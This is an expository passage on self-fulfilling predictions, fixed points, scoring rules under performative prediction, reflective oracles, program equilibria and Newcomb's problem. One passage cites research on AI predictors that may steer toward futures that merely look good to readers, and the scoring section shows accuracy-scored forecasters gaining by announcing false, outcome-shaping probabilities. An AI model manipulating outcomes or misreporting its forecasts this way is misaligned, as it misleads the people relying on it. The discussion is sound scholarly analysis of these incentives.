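The theorems assume almost nothing about physics. They hold in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and they would hold for machines that could solve the halting problem or send signals faster than light. They do assume that each device can conclude "yes" in some possible history and "no" in another. They also use a strict standard, under which a device must be guaranteed to answer a question correctly in both its positive and its negative form. A device that is nearly always right can fail this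 standard. Every device answers "Is your conclusion yes?" correctly, but fails the standard on that question because it can't also answer "Is your conclusion no?" correctly.

The first theorem shows that each device has its own question that it can't answer correctly, but another device may be able to answer it. Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity, some device can infer it, though the proof shows only that such a device exists mathematically, not that anyone could build it. He writes that the limits are unavoidable but often "not relevant", because we usually want answers to particular questions, not to every possible one.

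The question that defeats a predictor can be very narrow. A computer could predict every thermostat, comet and chess program and fail only on questions about its own next answer. Few people would mind that failure, but it matters more when something important depends on the answer, as the wired lamp does. Rummens and Cuypers note that a computer's gravity affects everything around it, but astronomers who calculate Jupiter's orbit can ignore their calculations' effect on the planet. Ismael likewise thinks that a forecast of the tides around New Zealand has practically no influence on them. She expects much more trouble with people, who respond to what others expect of them. Published election forecasts affect who turns out to vote, and investors use one another's predictions to decide what to buy.

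## Predictions that remain true after they are announced

An election forecast can change how people vote and still be right, provided that the forecaster has allowed for the change. Suppose that when a forecaster announces that a candidate will get a share *p* of the vote, the candidate actually gets

*f*(*p*) = 0.30 + 0.5*p*.

The reaction function *f* gives the outcome that follows each announcement. Some voters in this election like to back a winner, so a higher forecast brings the candidate more votes. If the forecaster announces 50 per cent, the candidate gets 55. An announcement of 55 would produce 57.5, and one of 57.5 would produce 58.75. Each corrected forecast needs a further correction half the size of the last, and the forecasts approach 60 per cent. If the forecaster announces 60, the candidate gets exactly 60.

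A prediction that stays true once everyone it affects has reacted is a fixed point of the reaction function. It solves *p* = *f*(*p*), the same kind of equation as the one for a computer that simulates its own world. Here 0.5*p* = 0.30, so the only solution is *p* = 0.60. The forecaster can work this out before publishing, so voters never hear of the earlier attempts. The method also works if voters prefer the underdog. With *f*(*p*) = 0.90 − 0.5*p*, a higher forecast loses the candidate votes, but a forecast of 60 per cent still comes true.

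### The proofs of 1954

Economists had discussed the problem of predictions that change what they predict since at least the 1920s. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of later work on such predictions, Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effects, from public ones, which can change events. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), they asked when a public prediction can still come true. Their example was the price of a commodity, which depends on how much suppliers produce and therefore on the price suppliers expect. They showed that under quite general conditions there is a prediction that will still be correct after it is announced. Herbert Simon showed the same in an article on elections published that year.

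A prediction can remain true after it is announced if the predicted quantity has upper and lower limits and the reaction function, which gives the outcome for each possible announcement, is continuous. Continuity means that a small enough change in the announcement changes the outcome only slightly. For a single quantity, such as a vote share, a graph proves the result. The horizontal axis shows the announcement and the vertical axis shows the outcome, both from 0 to 100 per cent, and a diagonal line marks where the two are equal. The reaction curve starts on or above the diagonal, since no outcome is below 0, and ends on or below it, since no outcome is above 100. The curve has no breaks, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the announcement at that point comes true. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees the same result.

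Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem proves that a correct announcement exists but doesn't show how to find it, so their conclusion that the main difficulties of predicting social events are "those of private predictions" is too optimistic. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the announcement. Suppose the voters in the first example react slightly less than the forecaster thinks, so that the true function is 0.30 + 0.4*p*. An announcement of 60 per cent then produces 54 per cent, and the correct announcement would have been 50 per cent.

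### Votes, lamps and thresholds

Critics objected to the use of continuity. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) argued that Simon's proof rests mainly on sociological rather than mathematical claims. In a letter defending his book *Impossibility*, Barrow wrote that Brouwer's theorem can't be applied to discrete things like choices. Votes do come in whole numbers. Suppose a candidate gets 601 votes after any forecast of 600 or fewer, and 600 votes after any higher forecast. No whole-number forecast is correct, but a forecast of 600 is wrong by only one vote. In general, if adding one vote to the forecast never changes the result by more than one vote, some forecast is wrong by at most one vote. The objection therefore matters little for vote shares in a large electorate.

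It matters much more when the only possible outcomes are yes and no. The lamp that does the opposite of any prediction it receives has no fixed point. Probabilities can repair this. Let the forecaster announce a probability *p* that the lamp will light, and suppose that the lamp contains a random device that lights it with probability

*f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*.

An announcement of one half is then correct, and over many trials the lamp lights half the time. But the forecast is no more useful than a guess by someone who knows nothing about the lamp. A lamp that reacts less strongly to the announcement allows a more informative forecast. If it lights with probability 0.99 − 0.1*p* when the announced probability is *p*, the correct announcement is 0.9.

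This repair works only if the target reacts gradually to the probability. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give an example in which it fails. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 50 per cent, and there are many cases exactly when they don't impose it. The actual probability of many cases therefore drops from 100 per cent to zero once the forecast passes 50 per cent, so no forecast is correct. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some authors, including Henshel, think continuous reactions are so unlike real social behaviour that the 1954 theorem rarely applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies a statistically correct public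 prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

Boeken and colleagues avoid the problem with a conditional forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it. This forecast is correct whatever the policy makers do, because it affects the number of cases only through their decision. If someone knows only which variables influence which, they can be sure that a correct forecast exists only in this situation. But a conditional forecast doesn't predict the decision itself, and for the contrary lamp it only describes the wiring.

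### Several forecasts that would all come true

A reaction function can also have more than one fixed point. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper that publishes the probability *p* of a run on a certain bank. Depositors read it and decide whether to withdraw their money, so the true probability becomes

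*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Announcements of 10, 60 and 90 per cent all come true, but 60 is unstable. If the newspaper announces 50 per cent, the true probability is 47.6, and if it keeps revising its forecast to match, the forecast ends up close to 10. If it starts at 70, the true probability is 71.8, and the revisions lead towards 90.

Even if the newspaper knew everything about the bank and its depositors, it would still have to choose which of the three figures to publish, and its choice can make a run nine times as likely. A forecaster in this position partly decides the outcome, even if it aims only to be accurate.

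Palacio-Vera uses bank runs as an example of people doing what they expect others to do. In his model, if everyone behaves this way and fully believes the forecaster, a public prediction can be correct even where a private one can't. The main obstacle in the model is the forecaster's credibility. Traffic is different, because many drivers avoid roads they expect to be busy.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives two reasons why a forecaster might make self-fulfilling predictions of bad outcomes, even though it might seem that nobody would act on them. First, people may help bring about an outcome that looks bad if doing so is in each person's own interest, as when depositors hurry to withdraw before the money runs out. Second, if people carry out only plans whose predicted results look good, a predictor that searches for predictable futures has an incentive to find ones that merely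 look good to its readers. The paper is about AI systems trained to predict, but the argument about depositors also applies to human forecasters.

### Why a forecaster scored for accuracy may announce something false

Forecasters usually get credit for accuracy through a scoring rule, which computes a number from the forecast and the outcome. Under the Brier rule, the penalty is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the announced probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The rule is strictly proper, which means a forecaster who can't influence the event gets the lowest expected penalty only by announcing the probability they believe.

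Oesterheld and colleagues asked what happens when the forecast does influence the event. The expected penalty then has two parts:

expected penalty = (*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)).

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and it shrinks as the true probability moves away from one half. A forecaster with no influence on the event can't change the second part, so it can reduce the penalty only by forecasting honestly. If it does have influence, it can also reduce the penalty by making the event more predictable.

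Suppose that 0.30 + 0.5*p* is now a candidate's chance of winning when the forecaster announces a chance of *p*, perhaps because donors prefer likely winners. The penalties are as follows:

| Announced chance | True chance | Penalty for being wrong | Penalty from uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

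The honest forecast of 60 per cent scores worse than a claim that victory is certain. In the bank example, a forecaster also gets the lowest penalty by announcing that a run is certain, and that announcement makes the chance of a run 94.6 per cent.

Such cases are common. If the forecaster moves slightly away from a fixed point, the penalty for being wrong hardly rises at first, because it is the square of a small number, while the penalty from uncertainty generally starts to change at once. A small move in some direction therefore nearly always improves the score. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for smooth reaction functions drawn at random under mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, except possibly where it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. The error is smaller if the forecaster has less influence. With a slope of 0.2 instead of 0.5 and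 the fixed point still at 60 per cent, the best announcement is about 63.3 per cent and the true chance about 60.7.

For events with two possible outcomes, some scoring rules can make the error of the best-scoring forecast as small as one likes, provided that the forecaster's influence is below a known limit. These rules must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. No proper scoring rule can do this for three or more outcomes. In a simulation of 948 random linear reaction functions with five outcomes each, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast's list of probabilities and the true list averaged 0.10. That is a large error for a forecaster with perfect knowledge, although nobody knows how closely random linear functions resemble real reactions.

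One remedy is to stop the forecaster from taking its influence into account. The forecaster treats the probabilities produced by its last forecast as fixed, chooses the best forecast for them, and repeats. This procedure went from 50 to 55 to 57.5 in the election, and any forecast at which it settles is a fixed point. But it doesn't always settle. With the lamp that lights with probability 1 − *p*, if it starts at 30 per cent, it alternates between 30 and 70 forever. If there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one it reaches.

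### Conditional forecasts and competing forecasters

Conditional forecasts create a different incentive to lie. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. A person uses a forecaster's probabilities to choose whichever of two actions is more likely to succeed. The first succeeds half the time and the second a quarter of the time. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happens. If the forecaster is honest, the person chooses the first action and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the first action succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, the person chooses the second, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The lie goes undiscovered because the person never tries the first action.

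Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and gives each its own score minus the others' average. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the person towards a more predictable action, because its rivals' scores rise too. It can gain only by being more accurate than they are. Hudson proved that if the person believes the most favourable forecast for each action, then in every equilibrium the person chooses the best action and all the forecasters forecast its outcome honestly. An equilibrium is a situation in which no forecaster can do better by changing only its own forecasts. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters rarely do.

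Boeken and colleagues instead remove the reward for predictability. They proved that ordinary scoring rules can't in general make forecasters honest when forecasts influence outcomes, even if the forecasts are conditional. They propose estimating separately the part of the penalty that comes from being wrong, and scoring the forecaster only on that part. In the election table, the honest forecast then has a penalty of 0 and the claim of certain victory has a penalty of 0.04. But the estimate requires at least two outcomes that follow the same forecast under the same conditions, and a forecast about a particular bank on a particular day produces only one.

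An honest forecaster may still be of little use. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that predictions can meet a very demanding standard for matching the outcomes they cause and still have the largest possible expected error. For example, an event's probability might always equal whatever the forecaster announces. An announcement of 50 per cent would then be true, but its Brier penalty would be 0.25, the highest of any announcement. Announcements of 0 or 100 per cent would also be true and would have no penalty.

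### Reflective oracles

Programs too can react to predictions of their own output. Turing's program *D*, for example, contradicts them. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction by letting the predictor answer at random in some cases.

Their predictor is an oracle, a hypothetical device *O* that programs can consult during a run. The programs can also toss coins. A question to the oracle consists of a program *M* and a fraction *p* between 0 and 1, and it means roughly "Is the probability that *M* returns 1 greater than *p*?" The oracle answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, and each answer is independent of the others. *M* may itself consult the same oracle. For programs that are certain to finish and return 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective if it always meets two conditions:

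- If *M* returns 1 with probability greater than *p*, then *O*(*M*, *p*) = 1 with certainty.
- If *M* returns 1 with probability less than *p*, then *O*(*M*, *p*) = 0 with certainty.

If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer, with any probabilities.

Let *M* be the program that queries the oracle about *M* with *p* = 0.5 and returns the opposite of the answer. Kleene's recursion theorem allows this self-reference. If *q* is the probability that the oracle answers 1, then *M* returns 1 with probability 1 − *q*.

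1. If *q* is less than 0.5, *M* returns 1 more than half the time. The oracle then has to answer 1 with certainty, so *q* would have to be 1.
2. If *q* is greater than 0.5, *M* returns 1 less than half the time. The oracle then has to answer 0 with certainty, so *q* would have to be 0.
3. If *q* is exactly 0.5, *M* returns 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle may answer at random.

Only the third case is consistent, so the oracle tosses a fair coin. That makes its answer to this question useless, but its answers to other questions are still useful. It always answers yes when asked whether *M* returns 1 with probability greater than 0.4, and always answers no when the threshold is 0.6. Someone can therefore find the probability to any accuracy by asking enough of these questions. If the program instead asks about itself with *p* = 0.7 and returns the opposite, the coin must be biased so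 that the oracle answers yes with probability 0.3.

In the same way, a Covid-19 forecast of exactly 50 per cent would be correct if the policy makers responded to it by tossing a coin.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

An oracle has to be consistent for every program at once, and there are infinitely many programs that can ask about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a consistent set of answers exists by treating it as a fixed point:

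1. Make a list that contains, for every question, a guess at the probability that the oracle answers 1, and for every program, a guess at the probability that it returns 1.
2. Revise each program's number by looking only at its first step. If the program stops there with 1 or 0, that is its new number. If it tosses a coin or consults the oracle, its new number is the average of the numbers for the two ways it can continue, weighted by their probabilities in the old list.
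3. Revise the number for each question (*M*, *p*). It becomes 1 if the old number for *M* is above *p*, and 0 if it is below *p*. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.
4. Look for a list that is one of its own permitted revisions. The answers in such a list are consistent with what the programs do.

The third step can permit many different revisions of the same list, so we need Kakutani's theorem, in a version for infinite lists, instead of Brouwer's. It requires that any mixture of two permitted revisions also be permitted, and that the rule have no gaps where it jumps. Being free to choose any number in a tie fills the gap between 0 and 1, where the policy makers' threshold caused trouble.

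The proof doesn't show how to build the oracle, but Fallenstein and colleagues also give a method for finding suitable answers to a finite set of questions that refer only to one another, if there is a limit on how often each program consults the oracle. A reflective oracle doesn't solve the halting problem. For programs that may never finish, the second condition applies only if *M* stops with output 0 with probability greater than 1 − *p*. If *M* is certain to run forever, neither condition applies, and the oracle may give any answer.

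### Predicting an action by deciding on it

An agent can use such an oracle to choose an action without first predicting what it will do. In one of Fallenstein and colleagues' examples, the agent gets $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. It values these outcomes at *u*(0) and *u*(1), on a scale from 0 to 1, and writes a program *E* that returns 1 with probability

(*u*(1) − *u*(0) + 1)/2.

The probability that *E* returns 1 is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is above one half, and performs the action whose number the oracle returns. Suppose action 0 takes $20, worth 1, and action 1 takes $15, worth 0.75. The probability is then 0.375, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes the $20.

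It would be a mistake for the agent to ask the oracle what it will do and then do that. Three sets of answers would be consistent: always 0, always 1, and a fair coin toss. The oracle could correctly predict that the agent will take the $15, and the agent would take it. An agent that does whatever it predicts has the reaction function *f*(*p*) = *p*, so every prediction it makes about its action comes true. It therefore can't use accuracy to choose between predictions and has to compare their results instead.

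Deciding is also the easiest way for an ordinary agent without an oracle to predict its own behaviour, as with the agent that has decided to open a door at noon. The prediction can stay true after the agent tells other people about it, but only if the agent is able to open the door, remembers the decision and doesn't change its mind. If it may learn something important before noon, it can instead decide on a rule, such as opening the door unless the fire alarm rings. It then knows how it will respond to the alarm, but it still has to predict by other means whether the alarm will ring.

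## Two agents that simulate each other

An agent can decide in advance how to respond to a fire alarm because the alarm doesn't depend on the agent's plans, but another agent's behaviour might. If two agents each try to predict the other by running an exact copy of it before acting, it's possible that neither will ever act.

### Matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Anna wins if the sides match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose both leave the choice to programs that can read and run each other. Anna's program is written to run Ben's and show the same side, and Ben's is written to run Anna's and show the opposite side. When Anna's program starts a copy of Ben's, that copy starts a copy of Anna's, which starts another copy of Ben's, and so on. No program ever gets a result from the copy it starts, so neither player shows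 a coin.

Faster computers wouldn't help, because the coins would have to match and differ at once for both programs to succeed. Wolpert's theorem that two distinguishable devices can't both infer each other rests on the same contradiction.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can succeed. Each player either takes $1 (defects) or has $3 paid to the other player (cooperates):

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
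|---|---|---|
| Anna cooperates | $3 each | Anna $0, Ben $4 |
| Anna defects | Anna $4, Ben $0 | $1 each |

Defecting earns a player one dollar more whatever the other player does, yet both players prefer $3 each to $1 each. Suppose each program runs the other and copies its choice. Both cooperating and both defecting would be consistent with that rule, but the programs run forever because no copy makes a first choice for the others to repeat.

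The loop arises only if both programs simulate. In an interview on episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Caspar Oesterheld, who studies such programs, explained that copying works well if the players move in turn. If Anna publishes her copying program first, Ben does best by submitting a program that simply cooperates.

Another approach is to look for a pair of choices consistent with both programs, without running either. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) object in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that there are often several such pairs, called fixed points, or none. The copying programs have two, and the programs for matching pennies have none unless they can randomise, as a reflective oracle would allow.

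### Program games

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs. Preston McAfee studied these games in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and Moshe Tennenholtz gave the idea its standard form in 2004. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player can gain by submitting a different one.

All three proposed the same program for the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If Anna and Ben both submit it, they get $3 each, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most $1. The program only compares texts, so it can't get into a loop.

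Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that program equilibria can reach any average payoffs that the players could produce by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least their minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the most they can be sure of getting when the others try to minimize it, which is $1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses this one as its benchmark.

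The theorem covers some lopsided outcomes. Anna might always cooperate while Ben cooperates only 60 per cent of the time, which gives her $1.80 on average and him $3.40. Anna can't improve on this if Ben's program defects against anything except the agreed text. Oesterheld told AXRP that he has mixed feelings about folk theorems because they also allow many outcomes that are bad for somebody.

Comparing texts is also fragile. If Ben's program has one extra space, or puts two instructions in a different order, both programs defect. Two people who write their programs separately are unlikely to produce the same text.

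### A program that sometimes cooperates without looking

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that responds to what its opponent does, whatever the opponent's text looks like. It follows two instructions:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without running the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy its choice.

Take ε = 0.05, and suppose that both players submit this program. Each copy then has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating at once and a 95 per cent chance of starting another copy. The chance that at least *k* nested simulations run is 0.95^*k*, so the average number is

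0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95/0.05 = 19.

About one run in a hundred needs 90 or more simulations, but the probability of an endless run is zero. The last copy in the chain cooperates without simulating its opponent, the copy that started it then cooperates too, and so on back to the beginning. Both players are therefore certain to cooperate, even though each program simulates its opponent 95 per cent of the time.

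Against a program that always defects, the ε-grounded program cooperates 5 per cent of the time. The defector gets $4 in those cases and $1 in the rest, an average of $1.15, compared with the $3 it would get by always cooperating. Defecting part of the time also earns less than always cooperating. Each extra percentage point of defection earns the defector one cent, but it also makes the ε-grounded program cooperate 0.95 percentage points less often, which costs the defector 2.85 cents.

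With these payoffs, two ε-grounded programs are in equilibrium if 3(1 − ε) is at least 1, so ε can be as high as 2/3. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives the same limit. For other payoffs, let *R* be what each player gets if both cooperate, *P* what each gets if both defect, and *T* what a player gets by defecting alone. Constant defection doesn't pay if

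*R* ≥ ε*T* + (1 − ε)*P*.

If *T* is very large, occasional defection may pay even when constant defection doesn't, so this condition is necessary but not always sufficient.

With a smaller ε, the program loses less to defectors but needs more computation. At ε = 0.01, it cooperates with a constant defector only 1 per cent of the time, but two such programs playing each other need 99 nested simulations on average. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, thought this wasteful because the copies only simulate each other. Oesterheld answered that a good compiler could detect that every such chain ends in cooperation and skip the simulations.

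The simulation provides only a sample of what the opponent might do, not what it will do on this occasion, because every copy makes its own random draws. This makes no difference to two ε-grounded programs, since every sample is "cooperate", but it matters in matching pennies. Suppose that each program shows heads without looking 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise runs its opponent and responds as before. Both programs now finish, but Anna's shows heads about 52.6 per cent of the time and Ben's about 50.1 per cent, and the coins match in almost exactly half of all games, as they would if the players tossed them.

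### Why two simulations per call may never end

The obvious extension to three players is to run both opponents and cooperate only if both do. But if ε = 0.05, each call starts 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 new simulations on average, so the second level has 3.61 and the tenth has about 613.

To find the probability *x* that the whole process ends, note that the first program either acts at once or starts two simulations, both of which have to end. So

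*x* = 0.05 + 0.95*x*².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 1/19. The correct one is 1/19, so the process ends about 5.3 per cent of the time. The probability of ending without any simulations is 0.05, and the probability of ending within one level is about 0.0524. Allowing more levels brings the probability closer to 1/19 but never above it.

Cooper and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever each call starts more than one simulation on average. Raising ε to one half or more would guarantee that the simulations end, but the programs would then act without simulating each other at least half the time.

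In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, each program can simulate just one opponent, chosen at random, and copy its move, because defecting in return hurts everyone, including the original defector. This doesn't work if players have to punish a specific defector. If Anna's program simulates Ben's and sees it defect, Ben may have defected first or may only have been punishing Carla for defecting in a deeper simulation. Anna can't tell which of them to punish unless she sees more of what happened.

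### How to make all the simulations end together

Cooper and colleagues solve this by coordinating the random numbers. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and a program that runs a copy of another can choose which part of the list to give the copy.

Suppose ε = 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. The program counts three numbers before the first one below 0.05. It then runs all the players' programs, itself included, with the first three numbers removed, then with two removed, then with one removed. A copy whose list begins with 0.02 makes its opening move without simulating anyone. A copy whose list begins with 0.88 runs one earlier round, and one whose list begins with 0.31 runs two, so no chain of simulations can be more than three levels deep.

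The results look like the first three rounds of a repeated game, and the program makes its real choice as if it were playing the fourth, so it can check who defected first. The copies can't detect that they are in a simulation, because they can't check whether numbers have been removed from the start of their list.

All the simulations end, but there can be very many. If there are three players and the first number below 0.05 comes after 19 others, there are 4^19 − 1 runs, or about 275 billion. Nearly all are duplicates, so a program that stores its results needs only 57 runs. Cooper and colleagues prove that the average running time is infinite without this storage when ε is small, but finite with it.

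With a shared list, simulating programs can reach any average payoffs that the players could produce together, as long as each player gets more than their minimax payoff. This is a full folk theorem. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) had already made simulations end together, but it used a shared random device that could detect how deeply nested each simulation was.

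The players have to agree on a list and on ε. Oesterheld told AXRP that the programs still finish if they use slightly different values of ε, although the comparison with a repeated game no longer holds. The programs also have to punish any player who uses private random numbers, because the others can't predict the result.

### What simulation can't achieve without shared random numbers

If each program has only a private list, it can still run the others on parts of that list, and the simulations still end. But the programs simulate different imaginary histories. Anna may defect in the history Ben's program simulates, while everyone cooperates in the one Carla's program simulates.

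Cooper and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, all three get 9 each, whatever the third does, but one lawyer can't stop a defector. (If several pirates defect, the first two in numerical order get 14 each.)

Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that uses its random numbers to defect three quarters of the time. The other two programs each detect this in at most three quarters of their runs, independently of each other, so they both hire a lawyer in at most 9/16 of all cases. Pirate 1 gets 10.75 pieces on average. If the others respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 still gets about 10.66. Both amounts are more than the 10 pieces from cooperation.

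More elaborate simulations don't solve this. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, no programs that use one another's text only by running it can keep all three pirates cooperating in equilibrium. Their result excludes programs that punish an opponent by running forever. Programs that compare texts can sustain cooperation, since 10 pieces is more than each pirate's minimax payoff. So simulation can achieve fewer outcomes than text comparison here, although it works much better when people write their programs differently.

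Private lists are enough in games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff whatever the others do. In these games, simulating programs can again reach every combination of payoffs above the minimax level that the players could produce by choosing independently. Exactly which outcomes simulation can reach in other games is still an open question.

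Simulating an opponent several times is safe if the opponent doesn't simulate back. Suppose Anna has $3 and can keep it or send it to Ben, which doubles it to $6. Ben then either keeps everything or returns $4. If Anna's program runs Ben's once and sends the money only if he returns the $4, Ben can raise his average from $2 to $2.25 by keeping everything a quarter of the time. If Anna's program runs his twice and requires him to return the $4 both times, the same strategy lowers his average to about $1.69.

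### Cooperation by proof

A program can also predict its opponent without running it, by proving something about the opponent's source code. FairBot, a program that Barasz and colleagues study, searches for a proof in ordinary arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Provided that arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

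When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, and each program's choice seems to depend on the other's. Löb's theorem shows which outcome occurs. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*. Here, *P* is the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.

1. If *P* is provable, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so *P* is true.
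2. This follows from FairBot's text, so arithmetic can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can therefore prove *P*.
4. Both FairBots find a proof of *P*, and they cooperate.

The two programs can have different text, or even be written in different programming languages, but it matters that they look for proofs of cooperation. Oesterheld pointed out on the AXRP podcast that the argument works just as well with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, so if each program defects when it can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperates, both will defect.

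An unlimited search for a proof may never finish, so real programs have to stop at some maximum proof length. Andrew Critch proved in 2019 that two such programs still cooperate if the maximum is high enough. Because proofs like his are hard to get right by hand, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) presents the theory in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof.

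FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everybody, although it could safely defect and get $4 instead of $3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof has to assume that arithmetic is consistent, since otherwise PrudentBot couldn't rule out that a FairBot would find a false proof and cooperate with the defector.

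| Program | With a reworded version of itself | With a constant cooperator | With a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | defects | defects | defects |
| ε-grounded, ε = 0.05 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates 5% of the time |
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| PrudentBot | cooperates | defects | defects |

Oesterheld isn't sure that exploiting constant cooperators is wise. A clever opponent might choose at random between submitting a constant cooperator and submitting a program that first tests how you treat constant cooperators. So when your program meets a constant cooperator, it may be in such a test.

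Programs that simulate their opponents can also cooperate with programs that rely on proofs. Oesterheld shows that the ε-grounded program and FairBot cooperate with each other. The ε-grounded program and PrudentBot also cooperate if PrudentBot tolerates an opponent that cooperates with a constant defector 5 per cent of the time.

The choice between proof and simulation depends mostly on the opponent. An ε-grounded program needs more simulations as ε is lowered to reduce the chance of exploitation, whereas the work of finding FairBot's proof doesn't increase. But Cooper and colleagues note that a large neural network is easy to run, while proving anything about it may be difficult or impossible.

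An agent can also choose badly because of what it proves about itself. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that takes five dollars when it could have taken ten. By Löb's theorem, it can prove that if it took the ten, it would get nothing, so it takes the five. The statement it proved is then true, because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.

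### Newcomb's problem

Barasz and colleagues compare the prisoner's dilemma between programs to Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

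If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, agents who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average, and agents who take both get $11,000. This is a strong reason to take only the opaque box. But the money is already in that box or it isn't, and in either case an agent gets $1,000 more by taking both. Under causal decision theory, the right action is the one with the best effects, so an agent should take both.

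When a predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, the problem resembles a prisoner's dilemma between twins, because the same program determines both the prediction and the choice. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether an agent in this position should act as if it were choosing for both copies or only for itself.

### An agent that simulates its predictor

If the agent and the predictor simulate each other, they can get into the same loop as the two copying programs. In 2010 Gary Drescher described a case without a loop, now known as "agent simulates predictor". The predictor has too little computing power to simulate the agent, but it understands how the agent makes decisions. The agent has enough power to simulate the predictor exactly, and does so before it chooses.

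Suppose the agent takes whatever is worth most once it has seen the result of its simulation. If it finds that the opaque box is full, taking both boxes gets it $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it finds that the box is empty, taking both gets it $1,000 instead of nothing. So it will take both boxes whatever it finds, and the predictor can work this out without running the agent. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent correctly predicts this and collects $1,000. A weaker agent that can't simulate the predictor, and takes one box because it trusts the prediction, gets $1,000,000.

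Those who think that a better decision rule removes the loss argue that the agent shouldn't choose an action after seeing the simulation's result. It should choose a policy, which specifies what it will do after each possible result. There are four policies, and they correspond to the four ways in which a lamp can respond to a prediction:

| Policy | Predictions that would be correct | Agent's payoff |
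|---|---|---|
| always take both boxes | "both" | $1,000 |
| always take one box | "one" | $1,000,000 |
| do what the simulation shows | either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| do the opposite | neither | $1,001,000 or $0 |

If the predictor can recognise the agent's policy, always taking one box is the only policy that guarantees the million. The agent can still run the simulation, as long as it ignores the result when it chooses.

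Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (2009) recommends choosing policies in this way. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best before it takes its observations into account. But Drescher meant his case as a challenge to this theory too. The predictor's answer is the output of a known program, so the agent can calculate it without observing anything. If the agent treats the calculated answer as certain when it compares policies, it will again take both boxes. The reply is to extend the theory to calculations, so that the agent also chooses its policy without relying on some of what it could have calculated.

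Defenders of causal decision theory deny that there is a mistake to correct. They think an agent that knows the box is full and still leaves $1,000 behind gives up the money for nothing, and that the predictor rewards agents who are disposed to do this. They can agree that an agent would gain by binding itself to take one box before the predictor decides, but they disagree about what it should do if it has made no commitment and the prediction is already fixed.

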